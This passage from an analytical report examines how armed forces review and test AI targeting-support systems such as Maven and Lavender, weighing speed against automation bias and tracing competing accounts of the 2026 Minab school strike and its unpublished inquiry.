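Including decision support systems in formal reviews would not solve the whole problem. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that reportedly generated targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed such a review. They think the danger came mainly from how the army used the systems, especially the speed and the number of targets. A lawyer who examined only the software would miss this. It would be more useful to ask what share of errors the people checking targets catch at the planned workload, and to require a new review if a commander later doubled that workload.

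A system's use can also change after it is approved. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey describe how operators experimented with it until it became a targeting tool. They call this "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a fresh review, as should changes in a model that continues to learn. This is sound in principle, but a full legal review of every software update would be unworkable. A force would have to decide in advance which changes are large enough to require one, and these should include a new type of target or a new role in approving strikes.

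### Britain's approval levels

JSP 936 has a wider reach than a weapons review. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images and tools that help to plan operations, so decision support is clearly included. Each use of AI receives a risk rating based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be, and the rating determines who has to approve it:

- **Critical or severe:** the ministry's second most senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers.
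- **Major:** a central body, such as the committee that approves investments.
- **Moderate or minor:** the command or agency concerned, which may delegate the decision.

If a system in service behaves unacceptably, the organisation must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

This procedure is much firmer than a list of principles, but its rating could understate the danger of automation bias. It measures "residual" risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, and in targeting software the human reviewer is usually one of those safeguards. A project team that assumes alert reviewers, when the real ones are tired and used to agreeing, could understate wrong approvals sixfold, as in the example at the end of the first section. The lower rating could then move the decision down to a less senior official, who would have less reason to question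 it. The rating should come with evidence of the reviewers' catch rate, but the published directive does not require it. The accompanying toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for teams that work with the ministry, so outsiders cannot tell whether the toolkit fills this gap.

Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who states each year, with evidence, that the organisation is following the policy. By October 2025, 17 organisations had named one. When a system passes from its developers to a fighting unit, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. The UK Ministry of Defence explained in its progress report that these senior officers make sure other people test and certify systems, but do not do so themselves. It identified a shortage of qualified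 people as the biggest difficulty. The directive's cover note describes the directive as an "ideal end state" and allows teams that cannot yet comply to plan a route towards compliance.

### The American toolkit

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. Project teams work through an online assessment called SHIELD, in which they identify risks, choose measures against them, record what they have done and plan how to monitor the system in use. The toolkit also directs them to software and guidance for particular tasks, such as testing a model for bias.

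The toolkit gives a conscientious team practical help that the five American principles lack, but it is voluntary and the team largely assesses itself. A British project with a severe risk needs a signature from someone outside the project. An American team, however, could complete the toolkit, discover that reviewers approve almost everything, and proceed anyway unless another rule stopped it. The wider American effort to put the principles into practice is also unfinished.

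### Australia tries out its method

Australia applied the ethics method from its Canberra workshop to Allied IMPACT, a command system it had built as a research prototype with the United States, Britain and Canada. In a 2018 exercise, the system let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, work that would normally take about 68 people. The resulting paper, *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), examined what might go wrong if a more advanced version went into service.

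The study found three gaps that would affect most military AI in Australia. Defence needed rules on when operators and commanders answer for decisions made with AI, training that matched this responsibility, and a policy on collecting and using data. The later policy on Accountable Officers fills at least part of the first gap. The study recommended teaching commanders how a system reaches its recommendations and when to question them, because commanders could trust an unfamiliar system too little or too much.

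The most useful evidence came from operators' experience in the exercise. The prototype gave no alert when a message arrived, so operators sometimes missed critical information. They also had no way to acknowledge a message, so an investigator could not have told from the logs whether they had seen it. One module was supposed to lead the operator through nine steps before firing a weapon. It once failed to update during an engagement, and another module described an engagement that it did not appear to have approved. When several engagements were under way, operators could not always tell which one the module was referring to, so they could have followed all nine steps with the wrong target in mind.

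Gaetjens and colleagues also anticipate software that would monitor an operator's voice and eyes and show less information when the workload became too heavy. This could prevent the overload that makes people defer to a machine. But it could also hide a report that should have stopped a strike, and it's unclear who would then be at fault. They also suggest that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not always be the most helpful, and that one closer to the way people reason might sometimes support better decisions.

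This was a modest study that one person carried out in about eight weeks, without time to examine Defence's existing policies. Devitt had also helped to write the method under test. The exercise had already revealed the prototype's faults, so the method mainly helped to organise them and work out what they meant for responsibility. That is still useful, but it suggests that a checklist works best after people have used the system under realistic conditions.

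### Testing the person and the machine together

Developers usually test a model alone. The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from this kind of test and were reported in Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, February 2024). Human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, or around 30 per cent in snow.

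These figures are poor evidence of how Maven performs now, because image recognition has improved a great deal since early 2024 and no newer public comparison appears to exist. They also cover only one task, and the report did not describe the test or separate missed tanks from false alarms.

They also leave out how well analysts do with Maven's help, which a commander needs to know. If analysts and Maven made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time (40 per cent of 16 per cent). An analyst who always knew which answer to believe could then score about 94 per cent, while one who always accepted Maven's answer would score 60. Testing the analyst and the software separately would not show where between those two scores their combined result would fall.

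In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments on tasks other than targeting. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If the same holds in targeting, Maven may have helped analysts identify tanks in 2024, but analysts' corrections to a more accurate successor could do more harm than good.

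A better model can even lead to more wrong strikes if reviewers relax. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 nominations.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 30 |

The newer model makes half as many errors and would pass any test of the software alone. Testing the model and reviewers together would reveal the problem, and the force could then retrain the reviewers or change the screen before using the model. The test might instead show that reviewers stay alert and that wrong approvals fall to ten, in which case delaying the new model would lead to more deaths.

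JSP 936 comes closest to requiring such a test. Teams must involve users in testing, including after they update or retrain a system. Where AI supports or replaces human decisions, they must also consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. But the directive sets no pass mark for the person and the machine together. A force could set one using the planted-error test from the last section, run under the workload and hours it expects in war.

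Even a good joint test has limits. Assaad and Dorsey point out that no data set can capture every feature of a battlefield and no simulation can fully reproduce one. They also report that developers have often cut testing short to save time. Reviewers may also be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested. Repeating a short version of the test in the field, after each major update and whenever the system moves to a new kind of terrain, would catch some of what the first test missed.

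## Reviewing targets when speed is valued

Reviewers who catch most errors in a test may catch far fewer in a war, when commanders want decisions quickly. Commanders often have good reasons to hurry, since a crew that takes too long to respond to an incoming missile may die, and a launcher that escapes may later fire on a city. But many targets are buildings, which can't move, and reviewing those just as quickly adds risk for little benefit.

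### What commanders gain from speed

Deciding faster than the enemy lets a force strike before the enemy moves, hides or shoots. Admiral Cooper said in March 2026 that AI tools help American leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that US officials also valued striking Iranian forces again before they could rebuild. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made the fullest official case in May. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, he told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that coordinating targets across Central Command's region now took hours instead of weeks.

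Some of this speed is harmless and may even prevent mistakes. Stanley said elsewhere that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, describes the manual process as inefficient and open to error at every step from collecting data to choosing munitions. If software copies the coordinates from one form to the next, staff save several minutes and don't swap digits by mistake.

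The official figures don't separate this kind of saving from time taken away from judgment. According to CSIS, an anonymous official at NGA, the mapping agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Civilians are no worse off if a request that used to sit in an inbox for two days now arrives at once, but they may be much worse off if the time saved was previously spent deciding whether a building was a drone workshop.

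Stanley told the subcommittee that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to more than three million users. As evidence, he cited the number of targets struck, the time saved and the growth in use. He gave no figure for wrong targets or civilian deaths, so his testimony is much stronger evidence that Maven is fast than that it works.

### How much time there really is

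Crews defending against missiles have the least time. If a missile appears over the horizon 30 kilometres from a ship and travels one kilometre per second, the crew has half a minute to detect it, identify it and shoot it down. Nobody can review a target folder in that time, so people have to exercise their judgment beforehand by setting the system's limits, as British policy allows.

The NSCAI, a US government advisory commission on AI that reported in 2021, defended this arrangement. It argued that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, people can remain accountable without overseeing every later step. The Patriot accidents show that automatic defence can still kill the wrong people, but incoming missiles are a fairly narrow class of target and don't usually resemble homes. ARI accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy at speeds no human team can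 match. It worries that armed forces will extend the practice from air defence to ground combat and cities, where modern AI may meet conditions unlike those in its training.

Mobile missile launchers leave only minutes for reviewing a strike. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson described how American analysts helped Ukraine find Russian launchers after the 2022 invasion. In one case they passed on the position of a suspected launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. A five-minute review would take up more than a quarter of that time, and a commander deciding whether to wait for it can't know if the launcher will still be there when it ends.

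Software can also create urgent decisions that nobody would otherwise have faced. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria. Most of the surveillance was on his compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, says he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

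If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. Without the detection, the commander would not have had to make that judgment in the middle of a raid. On another night, though, the vehicle might have carried gunmen, and the software would have saved the soldiers' lives.

Planners often have weeks to review fixed targets such as bridges, factories and headquarters. A commander who wants surprise can still review them slowly and then strike them all at once. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson cautions that AI was not the only reason. The figure also doesn't measure how fast American forces reviewed targets, since planners could have studied many of them for months. For such targets, the greater danger may be that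 the review is out of date, because a military building can become a school after it is reviewed. A check shortly before the strike only needs to establish whether anything has changed.

In a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working ten hours every day, that person would have had about four minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people presumably reviewed the same targets. But if the planning of fixed targets really did shrink to a few minutes each, much of the hurry was a choice.

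### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

The first section compared a targeting cell of about 20 people with its 2003 predecessor of more than 2,000. That comparison comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built and used Maven, and watched an exercise in June 2023.

The exercises ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The study mainly describes how the Army and its suppliers developed the software, and it gives no error rates. It is good evidence that a small team can find targets and pass orders quickly, but it can't show whether that team would notice a clinic next to a target.

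Probasco also reports that Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to attack it. If 20 people shared these equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Allowing five minutes per decision would take about 84 people working at the same time. That is more than four times the original 20, but even if those 20 stayed on for other work, the cell would be only about a twentieth the size of the 2003 cell. The Army could therefore give its reviewers several minutes for each target and still keep most of the saving in staff.

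### Lavender

The most detailed allegations of hurried review concern Lavender, one of the Israeli systems mentioned in the last section. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which summarises his report, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the Gaza war to adopt the system's lists of suspected militants, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. Officers did this despite knowing that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

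Fortune (2024) adds that Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and that its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people. If a tenth of the entries were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The army did not necessarily attack them all, and the error rate may have varied. Confirming that a target is a man would correct very few of these errors, since most men in Gaza were not militants.

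At 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list once would take about 206 hours of staff time. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,100 hours, which 31 people could do in ten days of ten-hour shifts. An army at war could probably find that many people, but five minutes might not be enough. Sources told the Guardian, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that in earlier wars officers would discuss whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser would then sign off the decision.

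The change may have come partly from a belief that people were the obstacle. Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, which republishes the +972 investigation, quotes a book by an Israeli intelligence commander on the "human bottleneck" in both locating and approving targets. Software that finds targets faster can save analysts tedious work, but the delay in approving them is often when somebody might notice a mistake.

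The Israeli military denies most of this. In its response to the Guardian, the IDF describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It says it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It also says that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

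The two accounts contradict each other on what the software does, but they could both be right about the orders, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. An analyst under pressure can spend 20 seconds on an "independent examination" and still formally comply with the order to conduct one. The IDF could have answered the allegation more convincingly by publishing how long reviews took and how many names analysts rejected.

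Outside assessments tend to support the critics on speed but leave the details open. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy, but warns that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems. The 20-second figure is one unnamed officer's account of his or her own habit, so treating it as an average for the whole army would be a mistake.

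### How a better system can approve more wrong targets

The last section gave an example in which reviewers relaxed after an upgrade and approved more wrong targets, even though the new model made fewer errors. A rise in the number of nominations makes this effect much larger. The expected number of wrong approvals is:

nominations × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

The table applies this to three invented cases, and adds the staff time needed to spend five minutes on each nomination.

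| | Slower system | Faster system, hurried reviewers | Faster system, careful reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations per day | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors missed | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong targets approved | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Staff hours for five-minute reviews | About 4 | About 83 | About 83 |

The faster system leads to 40 times as many wrong approvals, even though its error rate is half as high, because it nominates 20 times as many targets and hurried reviewers miss four times the share of errors.

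A defender of speed could fairly object that the daily totals are misleading, because the faster system also finds 950 real targets a day, while the slower one finds 45. The slower system would need 20 days to produce 1,000 nominations, and its reviewers would approve 20 wrong targets in that time. For the same number of nominations, the faster system with hurried reviewers does twice as much harm, not 40 times as much. It also finishes 19 days earlier, and the enemy might have killed many people in those days.

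But the last column shows that the force doesn't have to accept 40 wrong targets. If it gave reviewers enough time to catch errors as well as before, it would approve ten and still finish in a day. The review would take 83 hours, which nine people could cover in ten-hour shifts. If a proper check takes eight minutes, as in the earlier example, the total rises to 133 hours and 14 people. The force would also need more lawyers and more people to estimate civilian harm, but the extra staff still seem few compared with the number that the software replaces.

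Improving the software alone would be harder. With 1,000 nominations a day and reviewers who miss 80 per cent of errors, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 800 to cut wrong approvals to one a day. AI is improving fast and could perhaps reach that rate when identifying tanks in open desert, but it is much less likely to do so when judging whether a man who visits a particular building is a fighter or a plumber.

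Giving reviewers more time will not prevent every mistaken strike. If every record in the target's folder wrongly shows a school as a barracks, a reviewer who reads the folder for an hour will probably still approve the strike.

### Approval without control

Witnesses raised this worry with members of Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. Oliverio reports that they warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, and that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or its suppliers, so members heard one side from Stanley in May and the other from the critics in September.

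The calculation supports the critics' point. In the middle column of the table, a person approves all 40 wrong targets, and each approval could be lawful in form. The calculation doesn't prove that this is happening in Maven, because no one has published the share of errors that its reviewers miss. That figure would do more to settle the disagreement than further testimony from either side.

There is some indirect evidence on how AI targeting affects civilian harm. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, a paper for the think tank cep, Küsters and Conradie (2026) dispute supporters' frequent argument that greater precision will spare civilians. They say there is no evidence of such a reduction so far, and that precision means little if volume and speed remove the time needed to catch mistakes. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's models had reduced harm in Somalia, where American forces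 introduced them in December 2017. Civilian harm in fact rose. But the United States has not disclosed which strikes used the software, and other aspects of the campaign may have changed over the same period. The Somali evidence therefore weakens confident claims that AI saved lives there, but it can't show that AI caused more deaths.

### Ways to protect the review

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time, which a force could impose by keeping the approval button inactive for the first five minutes. American law does little to ensure such review. In a June letter to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the group behind *Hands on the Trigger*, warned that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people "without real human control". A minimum time would require the staff hours in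 the table, and some fleeting targets would escape. It would stop 20-second approvals but couldn't make reviewers think, so the force would still have to measure their catch rate.

A cap on volume instead ties the number of nominations to the number of reviewers. At five minutes each, one reviewer can handle at most 120 in a ten-hour shift without a break. A commander who wants 1,000 a day therefore needs nine reviewers, and one who has only three must choose the 360 most important nominations. The other 640 have to wait, and some may be real launchers or workshops. A commander can easily see this delay, whereas mistakes made in a hurried review usually come to light only after a strike, if at all.

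Forces could also match the length of each review to the risk. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 nominations are radar sites and vehicles far from any houses, and 200 are buildings in towns. Reviewers could spend two minutes on each of the 800 and 17 on each of the 200. This would take about 83 hours, the same as spending five minutes on every nomination, and is probably a better use of their time. But nominations can be sorted wrongly. If an old record lists a school as part of a military base, the school may get a two-minute review, in which the reviewer is least likely to discover the mistake. The sorting should rely on something other than the records behind the nomination, such as a recent image.

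Software can help find those old records. After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

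This seems to take the least work of the remedies, because a computer can compare dates across thousands of records while the reviewers do something else. People still have to resolve the warnings, though. If the software flags 100 of 1,000 targets and each takes 15 minutes to resolve, that adds 25 hours of work. Reviewers may also come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that the data is sound, which would lead to errors of omission. Maven can't correct the military's master databases by itself, so unless somebody corrects them, the same building could be proposed as a target again next month because of the same outdated entry. The public account of the changes includes no figures on how many bad records the new checks find or miss.

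Some organisations want militaries to stop using AI for targeting. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports that more than 200 groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in the military "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. They argued that a human in the loop risks "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed and scale. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urges a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states agree on rules.

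A halt would prevent automation bias towards targeting software, but it would also bring back the manual process, which needs thousands of staff and makes its own mistakes. A broad ban might remove tools that warn of schools and hospitals. Human Rights Watch's wording could be read narrowly enough to allow these tools, since a tool that gives a reason not to strike is hardly the basis for an attack. Governments at war are unlikely to accept either proposal, but the case for a moratorium becomes stronger the longer they decline to publish evidence that their reviewers catch errors.

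### When delay costs lives

Every remedy that slows a strike may leave a real threat in place for longer, and people may die as a result. Those deaths should count as much as deaths from striking the wrong building. The balance between the two depends heavily on the target, as a rough calculation shows.

Suppose 5 per cent of nominations are wrong, a five-minute review catches 80 per cent of the errors, and a strike on a wrong target kills ten civilians. The review then saves an average of 0.4 lives per nomination (0.05 × 0.8 × 10). If the target is a brick workshop, a five-minute delay does almost no harm, so the review is clearly worthwhile. Suppose instead that the target is a launcher with a one-in-five chance of firing within those five minutes and killing five people. Since 95 per cent of nominations are correct, the delay leads to an average of 0.95 deaths (0.95 × 0.2 × 5), and an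 immediate strike would save more people. If the suspected launcher is in a crowded street, where a mistake would kill 30, the review is worthwhile because it saves an average of 1.2 lives, more than the 0.95 lost to the delay.

This calculation shows why a single time limit for all targets would be a mistake. It is not the legal test, though, because the rules on precautions and proportionality apply to each attack, however good the average odds.

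Delay can also save lives in ways that are hard to predict. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report about a Chinese ship that US forces were preparing to board during the Iran war. An analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources believed the incident had almost started a war. It isn't publicly known how the error was discovered, but a faster operation would have left less time to find it.

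If urgent targets get a shorter review, staff will be tempted to call more targets urgent. The person who wants to strike is often also the one estimating how soon the target will move. A force could require that person to record why the target is urgent, and have someone outside the unit check a sample of these records each week. If half of the targets labelled urgent turn out to be buildings, which can't move, the commander should withdraw the shorter review.

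## Investigating a strike after something has gone wrong

When a strike hits the wrong building, an armed force that wants to avoid a repeat needs to know more than whether AI was to blame, because different faults need different remedies. Training reviewers to question the AI's output won't help much if the fault was a ten-year-old record, and a new database won't help if nobody checks it. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how hard it can be to tell such causes apart, especially when the military doesn't release its findings.

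### Separating automation bias from other causes

Suppose a reviewer approved a strike on a building that the software had labelled a drone workshop, and the building turned out to be a food bank. An investigator would first reconstruct what the screen showed at the moment of approval, including the confidence figure, the date of the image and any warnings. The current target folder may not show this, because staff may have corrected it since. The investigator would then find out what other evidence the reviewer could have consulted, such as a newer photograph or an aid agency's letter, and how much time the reviewer had to look at it.

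Investigators will find it harder to establish whether a careful person in the same position would have caught the error. Anyone who already knows that the building was a food bank will immediately notice the queue at the door. A fairer test is to mix the case with others and give them all to reviewers who have never heard of it. Only half the reviewers would see the machine's recommendation, as in the earlier test for deference.

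If the reviewers who see the recommendation reject the target much less often than those who don't, automation bias is again the likely cause. If few in either group reject it, the problem is the evidence or the reviewers' skill. If nearly everyone in both groups rejects it, the original reviewer may have been careless, exhausted or rushed. Repeating the test with the original time limit would help show which.

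This shows how reviewers tend to act, but not what a particular reviewer was thinking. A strike can also go wrong for several reasons at once. An outdated record may explain why the machine was wrong, while automation bias explains why nobody corrected it, so an investigator who stops at the record will miss the automation bias.

### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the local prosecutor's count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and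 26 teachers, while Iranian state media reported 182.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security, an American law and policy site, notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. A video geolocated by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door on the same day. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. According to The Yeshiva World, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

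By 2016 a fence separated the school from the Revolutionary Guard compound that had once included it, and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* adds that a watchtower was gone and that bright murals, mostly blue and pink, covered the walls. The school appeared by name on online maps and had a website. But Central Command worked out its target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

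### Competing accounts of the cause

Less than three weeks after the strike, the news site Semafor reported that people, not AI, had made the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list the United States had built up over decades. Analysts had missed the changes at the site or failed to enter them in the database. Other people would have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing old and new images they had little reason to doubt the record.

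Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since software can compare images or search the web much faster than an analyst. That is plausible, but what AI could have done is little evidence of what the AI in use did.

The commentary *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* also blames an ordinary database error. It supposes that planners gave the building an aim point in a contingency plan when it was still military, then kept the plan through years of routine reviews. This is informed guesswork, but there is a precedent that didn't require AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because targeting databases still had its old address.

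The Los Angeles Times later reported on a 2019 warning about the school. As The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises it, an analyst noticed that the supposed naval facility had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

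This is compatible with Semafor's account, but it shifts much of the blame from individual analysts to the institution, because somebody did the careful work and the organisation lost it. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA had also concentrated more on Iran's missiles, and on countries such as China and North Korea, than on Iran's navy.

In September, Bloomberg revived the explanation that AI contributed to the strike, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to EconoTimes' summary, Maven drew on the outdated military records and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The specialists who assess possible civilian harm had not examined the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

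凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, says that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. If both statements are right, some users were relying on the system for a check that its maker had never promised. Taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound would be an error of omission. It isn't clear how many staff expected Maven to make this check, or whether any of them were involved in the strike on the school.

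All these accounts accept that the record was out of date, but they disagree about whether AI helped the error go unnoticed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. This is probably the most reasonable reading. But to show that AI amplified this particular failure, an investigator would need evidence that people would have caught the error without it, and people had already reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry.

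It also matters little that the software did what its designers intended. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI systems in the war had largely performed as programmed, while the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Somebody still needs to check the records a program uses, because it can work as programmed and turn a wrong record into a recommendation.

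### What the reviewers could have known

The reports about what the computers showed are hard to reconcile. In July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes the warnings as messages that the intelligence needed vetting again. Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

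If that is true, a computer flagged the right concern and people went ahead anyway, so this part of the failure was not automation bias. The commanders seem to have decided that checking would take too long. Nothing suggests they thought the warnings were wrong, so it wasn't quite algorithm aversion either. Training them to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped, and might have made the warnings easier to dismiss.

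Other staff may still have relied too much on Maven. The warnings may have reached senior commanders but never appeared on the screens of the people preparing the targets. Or they may have covered so many targets that nobody connected them with this building. A record of who saw which warning, and when, would probably settle the question.

There was plenty of other evidence. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed the coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's summary. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the fence and the murals had appeared, so even the old imagery may have shown that the site had changed. A reviewer's ability to notice would depend on how sharp the imagery was and whether anyone compared it with earlier images.

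Nobody has published how long the reviewers spent on the school. The war's planners had weeks and the school was a fixed target, so the review need not have been rushed. But hundreds of new locations were reportedly added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and the United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, but that figure covers compiling the lists, so an investigator can't use it to determine how long anyone spent reviewing the school's target folder.

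The best available evidence that a careful person could have caught the error is that the analyst did in 2019. That analyst may have had more time or better images than a reviewer in February 2026, though, so an investigator would still want to give the original folder to new reviewers and see whether they catch it. It is also unclear whether Central Command asked intelligence agencies to vet the target, an optional step under US doctrine. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Either the agencies vetted the school and missed the error, or commanders skipped the step most likely to expose an old record.

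David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select targets by itself. But a human decision doesn't rule out automation bias, which can only affect an attack if a person is involved in the decision.

The outdated record and the school's separation from the base are well established. The claims about bypassed warnings and overreliance on Maven come from anonymous officials, some of whom were describing a review that outsiders can't read.

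### The unpublished inquiry

The US military assesses the results of a strike in up to three stages. Cohen reports that staff finished the first two within a week and found that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage as of early July, and Cohen's sources said that was unprecedented for a strike of such importance.

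A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the Pentagon had started a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, to replace the third stage. The investigators also had to be independent of any agency that might have contributed to the mistake. It makes sense not to put the DIA in charge of investigating an error that involved its own information. But as Cohen's sources pointed out, the investigators could still have used a DIA analysis as evidence.

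The general's findings reached Central Command in April. The same official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Twenty-five senators asked in July for the full report and an unclassified version, in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). In October, Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported that advisers to Pentagon head Pete Hegseth intended to hold the investigation's report until after the November elections. By late October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

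The secrecy may also have put other civilians at risk. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, although commanders who were still bombing Iran could have learned from it. Central Command could easily have shared some lessons without naming a source or revealing a plan. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine had asked what formal procedure an analyst follows to report a concern about a target, and what procedure then leads to a new review (Kaine, 2026). The 2019 note suggests that at least one of these procedures was inadequate.

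### What Central Command changed

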